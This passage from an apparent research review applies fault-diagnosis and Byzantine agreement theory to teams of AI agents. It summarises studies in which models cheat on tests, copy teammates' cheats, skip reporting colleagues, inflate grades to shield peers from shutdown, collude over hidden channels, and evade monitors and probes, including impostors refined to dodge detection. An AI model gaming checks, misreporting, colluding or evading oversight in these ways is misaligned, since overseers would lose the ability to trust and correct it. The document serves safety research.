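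With several faults, accuracy fell sharply even though the tally knew the number. These are the results of independent voting on the rehabilitation team:

| Model | One fault | Two faults | Five faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 58% | 19% | 0% |

DeepSeek's agents named both of two culprits 53% of the time. If they had found each one as reliably as they found a single culprit, they would have named both about 74% of the time, so having to get two names right explains only part of the added difficulty. The five-fault figures come from only ten sessions per model.

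Planting faults lets the researchers know the right answer, but it also means that only planted faults count. If the Fundamentals Analyst made a mistake of its own in some sessions, agents who noticed it got no credit. Every session also contained a fault, and the agents knew this because the protocol began by telling them that a hazardous event had occurred. The experiment therefore can't show how often a team would blame a member when nothing was wrong.

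### Did any culprit have a reason to lie?

None did. Every agent had instructions to put the system's safety first, which might mean "acknowledging your own mistakes" or accusing colleagues. The instructions included no penalty for being the culprit and gave no agent a goal that exposure would obstruct. In the first version of the protocol, the tally even gave confessions slightly more weight than accusations. On the trading system, an agent that named only itself had a weight of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for one that named a single colleague.

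Dellibarda Varela and colleagues don't say whether a culprit could still see the planted instruction when it voted. This could matter a good deal, because an agent that still sees an order to be reckless may think it behaved correctly, while one that no longer sees it may be no better able to explain its conduct than an outsider.

The results from the rehabilitation team also suggest that the culprits were not protecting themselves. In some scenarios two of the three agents were faulty, so the sound agents were a minority and the PMC model offers no guarantee. DeepSeek's agents still named both culprits in 13 of 30 such sessions. When all three agents, the sensor and the parent were faulty, the vote named all five in 4 of 10 sessions. This would be hard to explain if the agents were trying to hide their faults.

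So POIROT tests whether agents can recognise a fault, including their own, and report it honestly. In the theory's terms, its faulty members are more like broken processors than saboteurs. A culprit trying to avoid blame could read the summary of assessments, see whom the others already suspected, and accuse the same agent. Because the honest agents herded so readily, it might not need to do much more.

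### Games with a motivated liar

Unlike POIROT, hidden-role games include players who lie. In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the mafia. The other players try to identify them through discussion and vote to remove suspects.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game to four players: one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At night the mafioso kills a villager, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then hold two rounds of discussion and vote in secret on whom to arrest. The mafioso wins by avoiding arrest.

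The detective normally accuses the mafioso, and the mafioso almost always responds by accusing the detective. The surviving villager, who doesn't know either player's role, has the deciding vote and would be right half the time by guessing at random. The accusations alone don't show who is lying, and the villager can't test them, so it can only judge how the other two talk.

In 14,000 games among ten models, the best villager was Grok 3 Mini, which was right 85.7% of the time. The worst was Claude Sonnet 4, at 50.6%, which is no better than chance and behind much smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B. In one game, the detective announced that she had investigated the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, said it was leaning toward believing her, then voted to arrest her.

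These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Among them, general ability was a poor predictor of skill at spotting a liar. The weakest detector was a leading model of its time, and the strongest was a small, cheap one.

Costa and Vicente also found that a simple formula predicts the results fairly well. If *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins, then

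log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*)

Here *m* measures how well the mafioso's model deceives, *d* how well the detective's model conveys the truth, and *v* how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference. On combinations of models not used to fit the formula, its squared error was 77% lower than that of always guessing 50%.

According to the formula, a larger *v* helps the mafioso when *m* is greater than *d*. A villager that pays close attention to who is more convincing would do well against a clumsy liar but badly against a skilled one. This is the least certain part of the prediction, because the formula fits least well where the mafioso is most likely to win.

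A truthful witness also has to share what it knows. As detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of its games, but Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games. Irrelevant details also affected results. Detectives did about seven points better when they spoke last, and players named Bob did about two points better than players named Diana.

An outside reader of such games does little better. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of games with ten GPT-4o players, two of them mafia. It named at least one of the two in 52% of transcripts, compared with 38% for random guessing, and both in 8%. It did better with more conversation, naming at least one in 31% of transcripts after one day of play, which is below chance, and in 69% after three. Both models are several generations old, so the result is mainly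 of historical interest.

In these games, players vote only after hearing the liar speak. POIROT's results suggest having each agent record a verdict from its own evidence before anyone talks. A liar could then still vote but couldn't influence the other votes. This would help only if the honest members had some evidence of their own, and the villager in the four-player game has none.

### Agents that leave the checking to someone else

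POIROT requires every agent to write an assessment and cast a vote. Without such a requirement, agents in a team may not examine the work at all. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. None of the agents was a saboteur, and all had the same goals and model.

In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the task if missed. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which target mattered more. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

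Teams built less safe programs than single agents, but the difference varied greatly by model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's score was 59 points lower. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 it was about 35 points lower, and with Sonnet 4.6 only one point lower. A team's behaviour on one task was also a poor guide to its behaviour on another. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

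Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents that noticed harm said a particular colleague should fix it or argued that it didn't need fixing. It had to support each finding with a quotation.

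With Mythos Preview, teams tested the sepsis program less often than single agents, even though any of nine agents on a team could have run a test and one test counted for the whole team. Teams also noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did notice. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program, and many never looked at how the whole program behaved.

How much of the safety gap this explains depends on the task. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the five models. After adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, only four points remained. On the recommender, the same adjustment only reduced the gap from 12 points to 10. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that more testing would have closed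 the gap.

Several obvious remedies proved unreliable:

- a group chat for the whole team
- review of each agent's work by a colleague or the project manager, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system
- telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety
- requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the project manager

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, having a lead raised the team's score by 26 points on average, enough to match a single agent. Adding a document of safety requirements written by the project manager increased the gain to 32 points. On the recommender, a lead alone made no significant difference, but the lead and the document together recovered about nine of the 12 points.

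These agents were looking for product faults, not misbehaving colleagues, so the results are only indirect evidence about mutual testing. But they cast doubt on the PMC model's basic, unstated assumption that members carry out the tests assigned to them. An agent that sees a problem and doesn't report it returns the same verdict as one that found no problem. If most of an agent's testers stay silent about problems they see, accusations from the few who report them may not reach the threshold for a conviction.

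A safety lead is also a poor substitute for mutual testing when the lead may be faulty. If the lead tests everyone and nobody tests the lead, the team's diagnosability is zero, as it is with an untested coordinator. Having one agent test the lead would not be enough, because if the two accused each other, nobody could tell which was faulty. With two or more agents testing the lead, diagnosability would rise to 1, but no higher if the lead were the only one testing the other members.

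## Will most agents be sound, and will they report one another honestly?

Mutual testing is sure to locate faulty members only if they are a minority and the sound members report what they find. Whether AI agents meet these conditions depends heavily on the model and the task. In one experiment, no Claude agent cheated, and 90% reported a teammate that had. Most agents running on five other models cheated, and hardly any reported the teammate.

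### The chance of a faulty majority

Suppose that each of seven agents misbehaves on 10% of tasks. If they do so independently, four or more will misbehave on the same task only about 0.3% of the time. If they are copies of one model, and the same tasks trigger a flaw in every copy, all seven will misbehave together on 10% of tasks. Each agent is as reliable as before, but a faulty majority is about 37 times as likely. Such a group also never has a faulty minority, which is the case that mutual testing can handle.

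Using several models helps, but the mix matters. In this table, each model independently has a 10% chance of being faulty on a task, and all its copies share the fault.

| The seven agents | Chance that at least four are faulty |
|---|---|
| Seven different models | 0.3% |
| Three models, with three, two and two copies | 2.8% |
| Two models, with four and three copies | 10% |
| Five copies of one model and one each of two others | 10% |
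| Seven copies of one model | 10% |

If one model supplies four of the seven agents, it can create a faulty majority alone. Adding other models therefore doesn't reduce the risk until no model supplies more than three agents. Even seven different models may not fail independently. If 2% of tasks lead all seven to cheat, the chance of a faulty majority is at least 2%.

### How often current models cheat

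The AI security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for current models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

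The table shows eight of the 20 models. The rates for Grok and the two Claude models come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column gives the chance that at least four of seven agents would cheat at once if each cheated independently at the listed rate. If they always cheated together, the chance would equal that rate.

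| Model | Runs with cheating | Four or more of seven, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | less than 0.001% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | less than 0.001% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | 0.009% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 76% |

Seven copies of a reliable model can be safer than seven independent agents that cheat more often. Even if copies of GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated together, they would form a faulty majority in 0.8% of runs, compared with 2.6% for independent agents that cheat as often as Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

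But a model's average cheating rate doesn't determine how many members of a team will cheat at the same time. A rate of 8% could mean that the model cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the first case, a team of seven copies would usually have at most one cheater. In the second, all seven would cheat whenever they met one of those two scenarios.

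It's also unclear when to call such an agent faulty. If any tendency to cheat makes a member faulty, every copy of a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs is intermittently faulty, and a team made up of those copies is entirely faulty all the time. If a member is faulty only during the tasks on which it cheats, the 0.8% rate is more useful, but it still covers only the agent's own work, not its verdicts on others.

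Rates of misbehavior also vary with the setting. Sonnet 5.5 cheated in about a fifth of its attempts at *Truthgate*'s impossible tasks but in none of 180 attempts at similar tasks in another experiment. OpenAI's models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier Astra model attacked forbidden targets more often than its predecessors did. AISI ran those simulations with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Published rates may also be too low because automated monitors miss some cheating, which is why AISI describes its own counts as lower bounds.

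### What makes agents fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to respond alike to the same temptation. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested seven models in teams made up of three copies of the same model. Each copy had its own coding task. One of the five tests for each task contradicted the instructions, for example by treating 1900 as a leap year, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. To add pressure, the instructions told the agents that they had already failed three times.

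Each team also had a fourth member whose messages the researchers wrote. It either said nothing, said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or admitted it had cheated and said everyone did it. The table shows how many of the other agents cheated. Each figure is based on 60 agents.

| Model | Teammate silent | Teammate honest | Teammate admits cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
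| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even a team that mixed these models, with one agent from each of the seven, would have a faulty majority about 90% of the time if each agent cheated independently at the rate it showed with a silent teammate. These tasks were extreme because no honest solution could pass, but a wide range of models also cheat when an honest solution exists. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks. All but one cheated, and 37% of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

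Shared instructions can also make agents fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Agents on a team usually get the same instructions even when they come from different developers, so mixing models wouldn't remove this cause.

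An attacker can also mislead several agents at once, whoever trained them, by corrupting the output of a search tool they all rely on. In the undefended teams that *PropGuard* tested, attacks through corrupted tools succeeded 41–48% of the time, depending on whether the agents were arranged in a chain, a tree or a star.

Mixing models helps most against a flaw that one developer's training introduced. To protect against flaws in shared instructions or tools, a team would have to vary those as well.

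### How one cheat becomes many

The PMC model assumes that no member becomes faulty during testing. Vaid's experiments, with 20,111 agents, show that seeing a colleague's cheat can be enough to make an agent cheat. Among agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the record listed as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

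Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Claude models may not always resist. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

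Cheating can spread among agents even when a reviewer correctly identifies it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats (34%) then cheated themselves. If one agent in a group of seven cheats, and each of the other six independently follows it at that rate, most of the group will end up cheating about one time in three.

Vaid considers two reasons why agents copied the cheat. They may have taken its acceptance as permission, or they may simply have learned a method that works, since every honest solution failed the faulty test. Both probably contribute. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters, but most agents still copied the cheat.

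Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the other 191 rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The cheaters were still well short of a majority, but they were clustered. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This clustering is a particular danger when neighbours also test each other.

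Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating by speaking up. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with their warnings and 30% without them. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Cheating also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

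In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, a teammate's message had the most effect on models that had not already decided whether to cheat. It strongly affected DeepSeek, but 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had cheated before the message arrived, and none of them read it. Some agents also adopted the teammate's excuse. When the teammate admitted cheating, 13.7% of the agents that cheated described cheating as normal, often as the team's own practice, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. An agent that thinks cheating is normal seems unlikely to accuse a teammate of it.

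### Do agents report a colleague that cheats?

Ozer and colleagues also checked whether agents mentioned the teammate's admission in their final reports to the user. About 126 of the 420 agents in those teams did, including 108 of the 120 Claude agents. Only 6% of the 300 agents running on other models did.

The low figure for the other models covers 300 agents, of which 278 themselves cheated, and the theory already allows faulty members to say nothing. Only 22 were sound, too few to show whether sound agents running those models stay silent. The Claude agents were all sound, and 90% of them reported the cheating. Some of the remaining 10% may never have read the admission.

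This was also an easy test of honesty, because the teammate confessed and the agents didn't have to find evidence. But nobody asked the agents to assess their teammates, and a direct request might have produced more reports. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team's chat made little difference, with 31% reporting the teammate compared with 29% otherwise.

Even a reporting rate of 90% can be too low for a small group. Suppose that seven agents all test each other, the reader requires four accusations to convict, and the faulty members never accuse each other. If sound agents never make false accusations but sometimes keep quiet, these are the chances of convicting a given faulty member:

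| Chance that a sound agent reports a fault | One faulty, six sound | Three faulty, four sound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 98% | 66% |
| 50% | 34% | 6% |

If three members are faulty, all four sound ones have to accuse a faulty member to convict it. A lower threshold would allow a conviction even if a sound member stayed silent, but three faulty members could then convict a sound one by accusing it together.

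### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

An agent may be less willing to report a fault if the report could get another agent shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley found that every model they evaluated sometimes acted to protect another model. They tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others, all of which newer models have since replaced.

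Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models that were assigned to grade their peers and inflated the scores of weak performers to keep them above the shutdown threshold, although the prompt didn't mention protecting them. Some graded accurately when they thought humans were watching but changed the scores when they thought nobody was. In the PMC model's terms, the grader passes a member it knows to be faulty.

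A separate replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the effect with five of the models and also confirmed that models were more protective of a peer they had worked well with. But they were no more protective of an AI agent facing shutdown than of a human employee facing dismissal. A general reluctance to harm a colleague is therefore a more likely explanation than loyalty among AI systems. *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026) similarly suggests that models may have learned human attitudes to loyalty from their training data or stretched a rule against causing harm to cover deleting a model.

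According to *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, some critics also think that the setup shaped the results and that the models may have recognised they were in a simulation. Potter replied that the researchers had never claimed that models have a genuine motive to protect each other. A false approval is equally misleading to someone counting verdicts, whatever caused it. It matters more whether the models would act the same way in real work, which these experiments can't settle.

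In the replication, a good working history made agents more protective, which is a reason not to have close collaborators test each other. Agents were also reluctant to cause a colleague's dismissal, so they might report more honestly if they didn't know what would happen to the colleague, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

### Collusion and honest coordination

Collusion by a fixed minority doesn't weaken the half limit's guarantee, but colluders may recruit others until they are a majority. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents would use a secret channel when one was available. Over 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, two agents exchanged 1,869 private messages, openly planning to target players outside their alliance. Alliances are a natural tactic in such a game, so this is weaker evidence about agents doing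 ordinary work.

*Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that agents could also find others willing to collude during public discussion, sometimes without instructions to signal to each other. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges and had difficulty telling them from legitimate collaboration. Mixing different models does not reliably disrupt collusion either, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies agents that set prices in a simulated market.

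Some researchers have therefore tried to detect collusion from a model's internal activity, using small classifiers called probes. In earlier tests, the probes were almost perfect. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that they mostly detected whether an agent had been told to collude, rather than whether it had decided to.

Mohsin and Rahman tested the probes on simulated committees of three to eight agents, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some agents, the colluders, followed a secret instruction to push the worse option. Others received the same instruction but refused, and a third type coordinated in private for an honest reason. The researchers scored each monitor by the chance that it would rate a random colluder as more suspicious than a random agent of another type, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

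An existing probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from agents that had refused to collude. Another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. Mistaking refusers for colluders would be especially harmful in mutual testing, because a refuser is a sound member and may be the best witness against the others.

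Testing monitors after the vote had also made them look better than they were. A simple rule that flagged votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Reading the public discussion didn't help much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for that option before the vote. The best monitor of public positions caught only 5% of attempts with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

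Mohsin and Rahman then gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the model's internal activity contains some information about the decision. Used as a monitor, the probe caught 45% of attempts and raised false alarms in 1% of the other cases. If one group in a hundred were colluding, only about three in ten alarms would be real.

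Probes did much better when the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model's weights instead of putting it in the instructions. They scored 0.995, even before the agents had said anything suspicious in public. This is encouraging for finding hidden goals, although Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probes may have detected some other trace of the training.

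## Who should collect the verdicts and act on them?

The half limit applies only when the reader doesn't already know a sound member. If the reader knows one that can test everyone else, *n* − 1 tests are enough to find all the faulty members, however many there are. For a group of 100, that is 99 tests. The factory inspector, who started without such a member, needed up to 148.

A sound tester is always right, so each of its verdicts settles the status of one member. When Reds and Blues accuse each other, the reader's only difficulty is knowing which camp to believe, and having one trusted Red resolves that. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, by Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, credits Nakajima with proposing in 1981 that a sound processor, once found, should test all the others.

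The trusted member has to be able to reach everyone. In a ring of 100 where each member can test the neighbour on either side, the trusted member can test its two neighbours, believe the reports of those that pass about the next members along, and continue around the ring. One faulty member on each side is enough to cut it off from the rest.

A trusted AI judge also has to be accurate, which is harder to arrange than honesty. If its mistakes were independent, a judge with the 8% false-accusation rate estimated earlier from the sabotage experiments would accuse at least one of 19 innocent agents about 79% of the time.

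A trusted reader has an easier job than a trusted tester, since it only collects verdicts and does the arithmetic. A short program can do that, and anyone with the same verdicts can check the result. But Barborak and colleagues point out that sending everything to a central supervisor takes time and messages, and makes the whole system depend on the supervisor's reliability.

### Diagnosis without an outside reader

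In *Distributed fault-tolerance for large multiprocessor systems*, Kuhl and Reddy (1980) showed how each processor can diagnose all the others for itself. It tests its neighbours, accepts the reports of those it finds sound, and continues outward through the processors those reports approve. Each conclusion rests on a chain of approvals that starts with the processor itself, so if that processor is sound, every other processor in the chain is too.

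*Distributed Diagnosis and the System User* (1988) states that every sound member is guaranteed to reach the correct diagnosis if the number of faulty members is no larger than the test graph's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would leave no chain of tests from some remaining member to another. If there are fewer faulty members than this, a chain of sound members connects any two sound ones. If there are exactly this many, they may cut a sound member off from the others, but that member will then have identified all the faulty ones and can conclude that everyone else is sound.

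When every member tests every other, a sound member can identify all the faulty ones even if they are the majority. One sound member among seven would correctly list the other six. But only that member has the correct list, and the half limit still applies to an outsider, who would receive up to seven different lists. According to the 1988 paper, the diagnosis may therefore be useless to a user who has to repair the faulty units or collect results from the sound ones. Butler and Rosen describe the usual answer, which is to accept the most common list. Faulty members can all submit the same false list, however, so this is safe only if most members are sound.

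Working processors can also act without an outsider, by refusing to communicate with those they have found faulty. Hosseini, Kuhl and Reddy (1988), in *On self-fault diagnosis of the distributed systems*, used no central facility and had each processor work out which processors and communication paths had failed. Like outvoting, refusing to communicate doesn't stop an AI agent that can act on its own.

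### Members that tell their colleagues different things

Suppose a team of seven has agreed to drop any agent that four members accuse. Three members accuse agent X. A faulty member tells some members that it accuses X too, and tells the others that it doesn't. Some members count four accusations and drop X, while the rest count three and keep working with it.

To prevent this, the sound members need Byzantine agreement. They must all record the same verdict from each member, and they must record a sound member's verdict as it was sent. With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*t* + 1 members to guarantee this.

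Three members are too few to agree reliably on a verdict if one may be faulty. Suppose A sends a verdict to B and C, who then tell each other what they received. B received a 1, but C reports receiving a 0. If C is lying, A is sound, so B must record 1. If C did receive a 0, it must likewise record 0 in case B is lying. But if A sent them different verdicts, B and C are both sound and have recorded different verdicts. The same argument applies to any group of 3*t* members in which *t* may be faulty, with the group divided into three camps of *t*.

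A fourth member makes a majority possible. In this example A is faulty, and sends a 1 to B and C but a 0 to D. The other three then tell each other what they received:

| Member | Received from A | Heard from the other two | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 from C, 0 from D | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 from B, 0 from D | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 from B, 1 from C | 1 |

If D is faulty and A is not, B and C each receive the true verdict from A and from each other, so D can't change the majority.

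A group that must reach agreement despite *t* faulty members needs at least *t* + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case. It also tolerates fewer faulty members than an outside reader who receives every verdict directly can. Seven members can reach agreement if at most two are faulty, while the reader can handle three. For 100 members, the limits are 33 and 49.

### What signatures and logs restore

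If A has to sign its verdicts, B and D can show each other the signed 1 and the signed 0. Together these prove that A is faulty, even if B and D don't trust each other. According to Barborak and colleagues, unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit, as long as the network has enough separate paths for messages to get past the faulty members.

Every sound member then has the same verdicts and can do the reader's calculation. But signatures don't help an outsider choose between the Reds and the Blues, because both can sign their accusations.

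If anyone can check the evidence of a fault, the group doesn't have to trust the member who reports it. In PeerReview, a system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel published in 2007, each computer logs every message it sends or receives, in a form that makes later changes detectable. Other computers act as witnesses and replay the log on a reference copy of the software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the log is proof of the fault. A computer that is working correctly can use its own log to refute a false accusation. One witness that is working correctly is enough to expose such a fault, even if all the other witnesses are faulty.

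Replaying signed logs works less well for AI agents. The replay needs reproducible settings, and it only compares the agent with its own model. A model that cheats on a task will cheat again in the replay, so the outputs will match. Signed logs can therefore expose an agent that altered or hid its messages, but someone still has to judge whether the recorded conduct was acceptable.

### Can AI agents reach agreement?

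In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these starting numbers. The agents' only goal was to agree, and they had no preference among the numbers. In each of up to 50 rounds, every agent proposed a number, explained its choice to the others and voted on whether to stop.

Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without saboteurs ended in valid agreement. The success rate was 67% for the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, and 16% for Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 47% in groups of four to 33% in groups of sixteen. Merely telling the Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might be present lowered their success rate from 75% to 59%. When the researchers added real saboteurs to a group of eight honest agents, agreement became even rarer. The groups usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid number.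 These saboteurs had to send everyone the same message, so the problem was easier than the one Byzantine agreement solves.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using Llama 3.2 3B. In theory, 15 honest members can reach agreement despite as many as seven faulty ones. In one set of runs, the agents agreed in seven of ten runs with no saboteurs, one of ten with two saboteurs, and three of ten with four. Extra rounds didn't reliably help.

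Anand and Pappas then put a simple filter in front of each agent. It sorted the proposed numbers and removed as many from each end as there were saboteurs. All ten runs now ended in agreement, with two saboteurs and with four. The filter also worked when it removed six from each end, more than necessary, which matters because a real team would know only an upper limit on the number of saboteurs. These saboteurs were easy to filter out because they proposed extreme numbers, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur proposing plausible numbers could get past the filter.

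These failures are consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a suitable procedure exists but not that agents talking freely will find it. The models were also small, and current ones would probably do better. But there's little reason to rely on them for this, because ordinary software can run the agreement procedure exactly, with the agents supplying only their verdicts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees can't apply to agents whose outputs vary from run to run, and using software answers part of that objection. The survey also objects that the number of compromised agents may grow as an attack spreads. This is harder to answer, because voting software can't restore the guarantees once that number exceeds the limit they assume.

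### A chess team with an impostor

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) measured what a group loses by monitoring its own members. Four agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team against Stockfish, a chess program set to the level of a strong human player. On each turn, Stockfish gave the team four possible moves, ranging from best to worst, without showing how they ranked. Each agent analysed one move, read the others' analyses, recommended a move and voted.

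In some games one agent was an impostor. It privately evaluated its assigned move, reported the opposite with invented reasons, and then argued for a move that was weak but not bad enough to expose it. The researchers refined the impostors' tactics over many generations, selecting those that did the most damage and escaped detection. They also trained a small language model, using only the early tactics, to read the discussion and estimate the probability that each agent was the impostor.

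The table gives the median final position over 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn. A positive score means the team was ahead. One agent playing alone scored 0.

| Team | No detector | Detector reports to the agents | Detector expels suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | +198 | +93 | not tested |
| All honest, but warned | +46.5 | +33 | not tested |
| One weak but honest player | +91 | not tested | not tested |
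| One weak but honest player, others warned | +64 | not tested | not tested |
| Early impostor | −116 | not tested | not tested |
| Early impostor, others warned | +72 | not tested | not tested |
| Refined impostor | −284.5 | +30.5 | +262 |
| Refined impostor, others warned | +145 | +31.5 | not tested |

An honest team played about a pawn and a half worse when told that one member might be an impostor. The agents treated the possibility as a certainty and accused each other, and some accused themselves. They also generated 57% more text while thinking.

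But the warning helped a great deal when there was an impostor, turning a lost position into a winning one against the refined tactics. Taken at face value, the medians imply that a warning would improve results on average if more than about a quarter of games had a refined impostor, or more than 45% had one using the early tactics. Most teams presumably face saboteurs less often than that, so the advice against standing warnings seems right for them, but for a team under active attack, a warning is much better than nothing.

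### Reporting a suspect or removing it

Showing the detector's estimates to the agents before they voted brought the team facing a refined impostor back to roughly even. The same reports harmed an honest team. The reports nearly always gave every agent a 0% probability of being the impostor, which should have been reassuring, but the agents interpreted it that way in only 28% of their readings. In 29% they took the zeros as proof of their colleagues' competence, and in 10% as a sign of guilt. Some of the warned agents reasoned that since everyone else was innocent, they must be the impostor.

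The agents then herded, as POIROT's agents did when they read each other's opinions. Honest agents who had recommended the best move against the majority gave it up 85% of the time with the reports, compared with 31% without them.

The team recovered fully only when the detector acted alone, silently expelling any agent it rated more likely than not to be the impostor. Its score of +262 was slightly above the honest team's +198, though Le Mercier and colleagues regard the two as practically equal. The detector flagged refined impostors in only about a third of their turns, but one flag was enough to remove an impostor for the rest of the game. It expelled the impostor in 89% of games, after seven moves on average, and expelled one honest agent across all the games. A team of three honest agents evidently plays about as well as a team of four, so removing an agent did little harm. It would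 do more harm in a team where each member has a skill the others lack.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the detector had trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the agents had only a warning and no power to expel anyone. Without such training, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 39% of impostors when it judged complete discussions, and 70% of its accusations were correct. The study is good evidence against having members voice their suspicions while they work, but it doesn't test a group whose members vote in private and let someone outside remove the culprits. POIROT's independent votes suggest that this might work, although its culprits weren't trying to hide.

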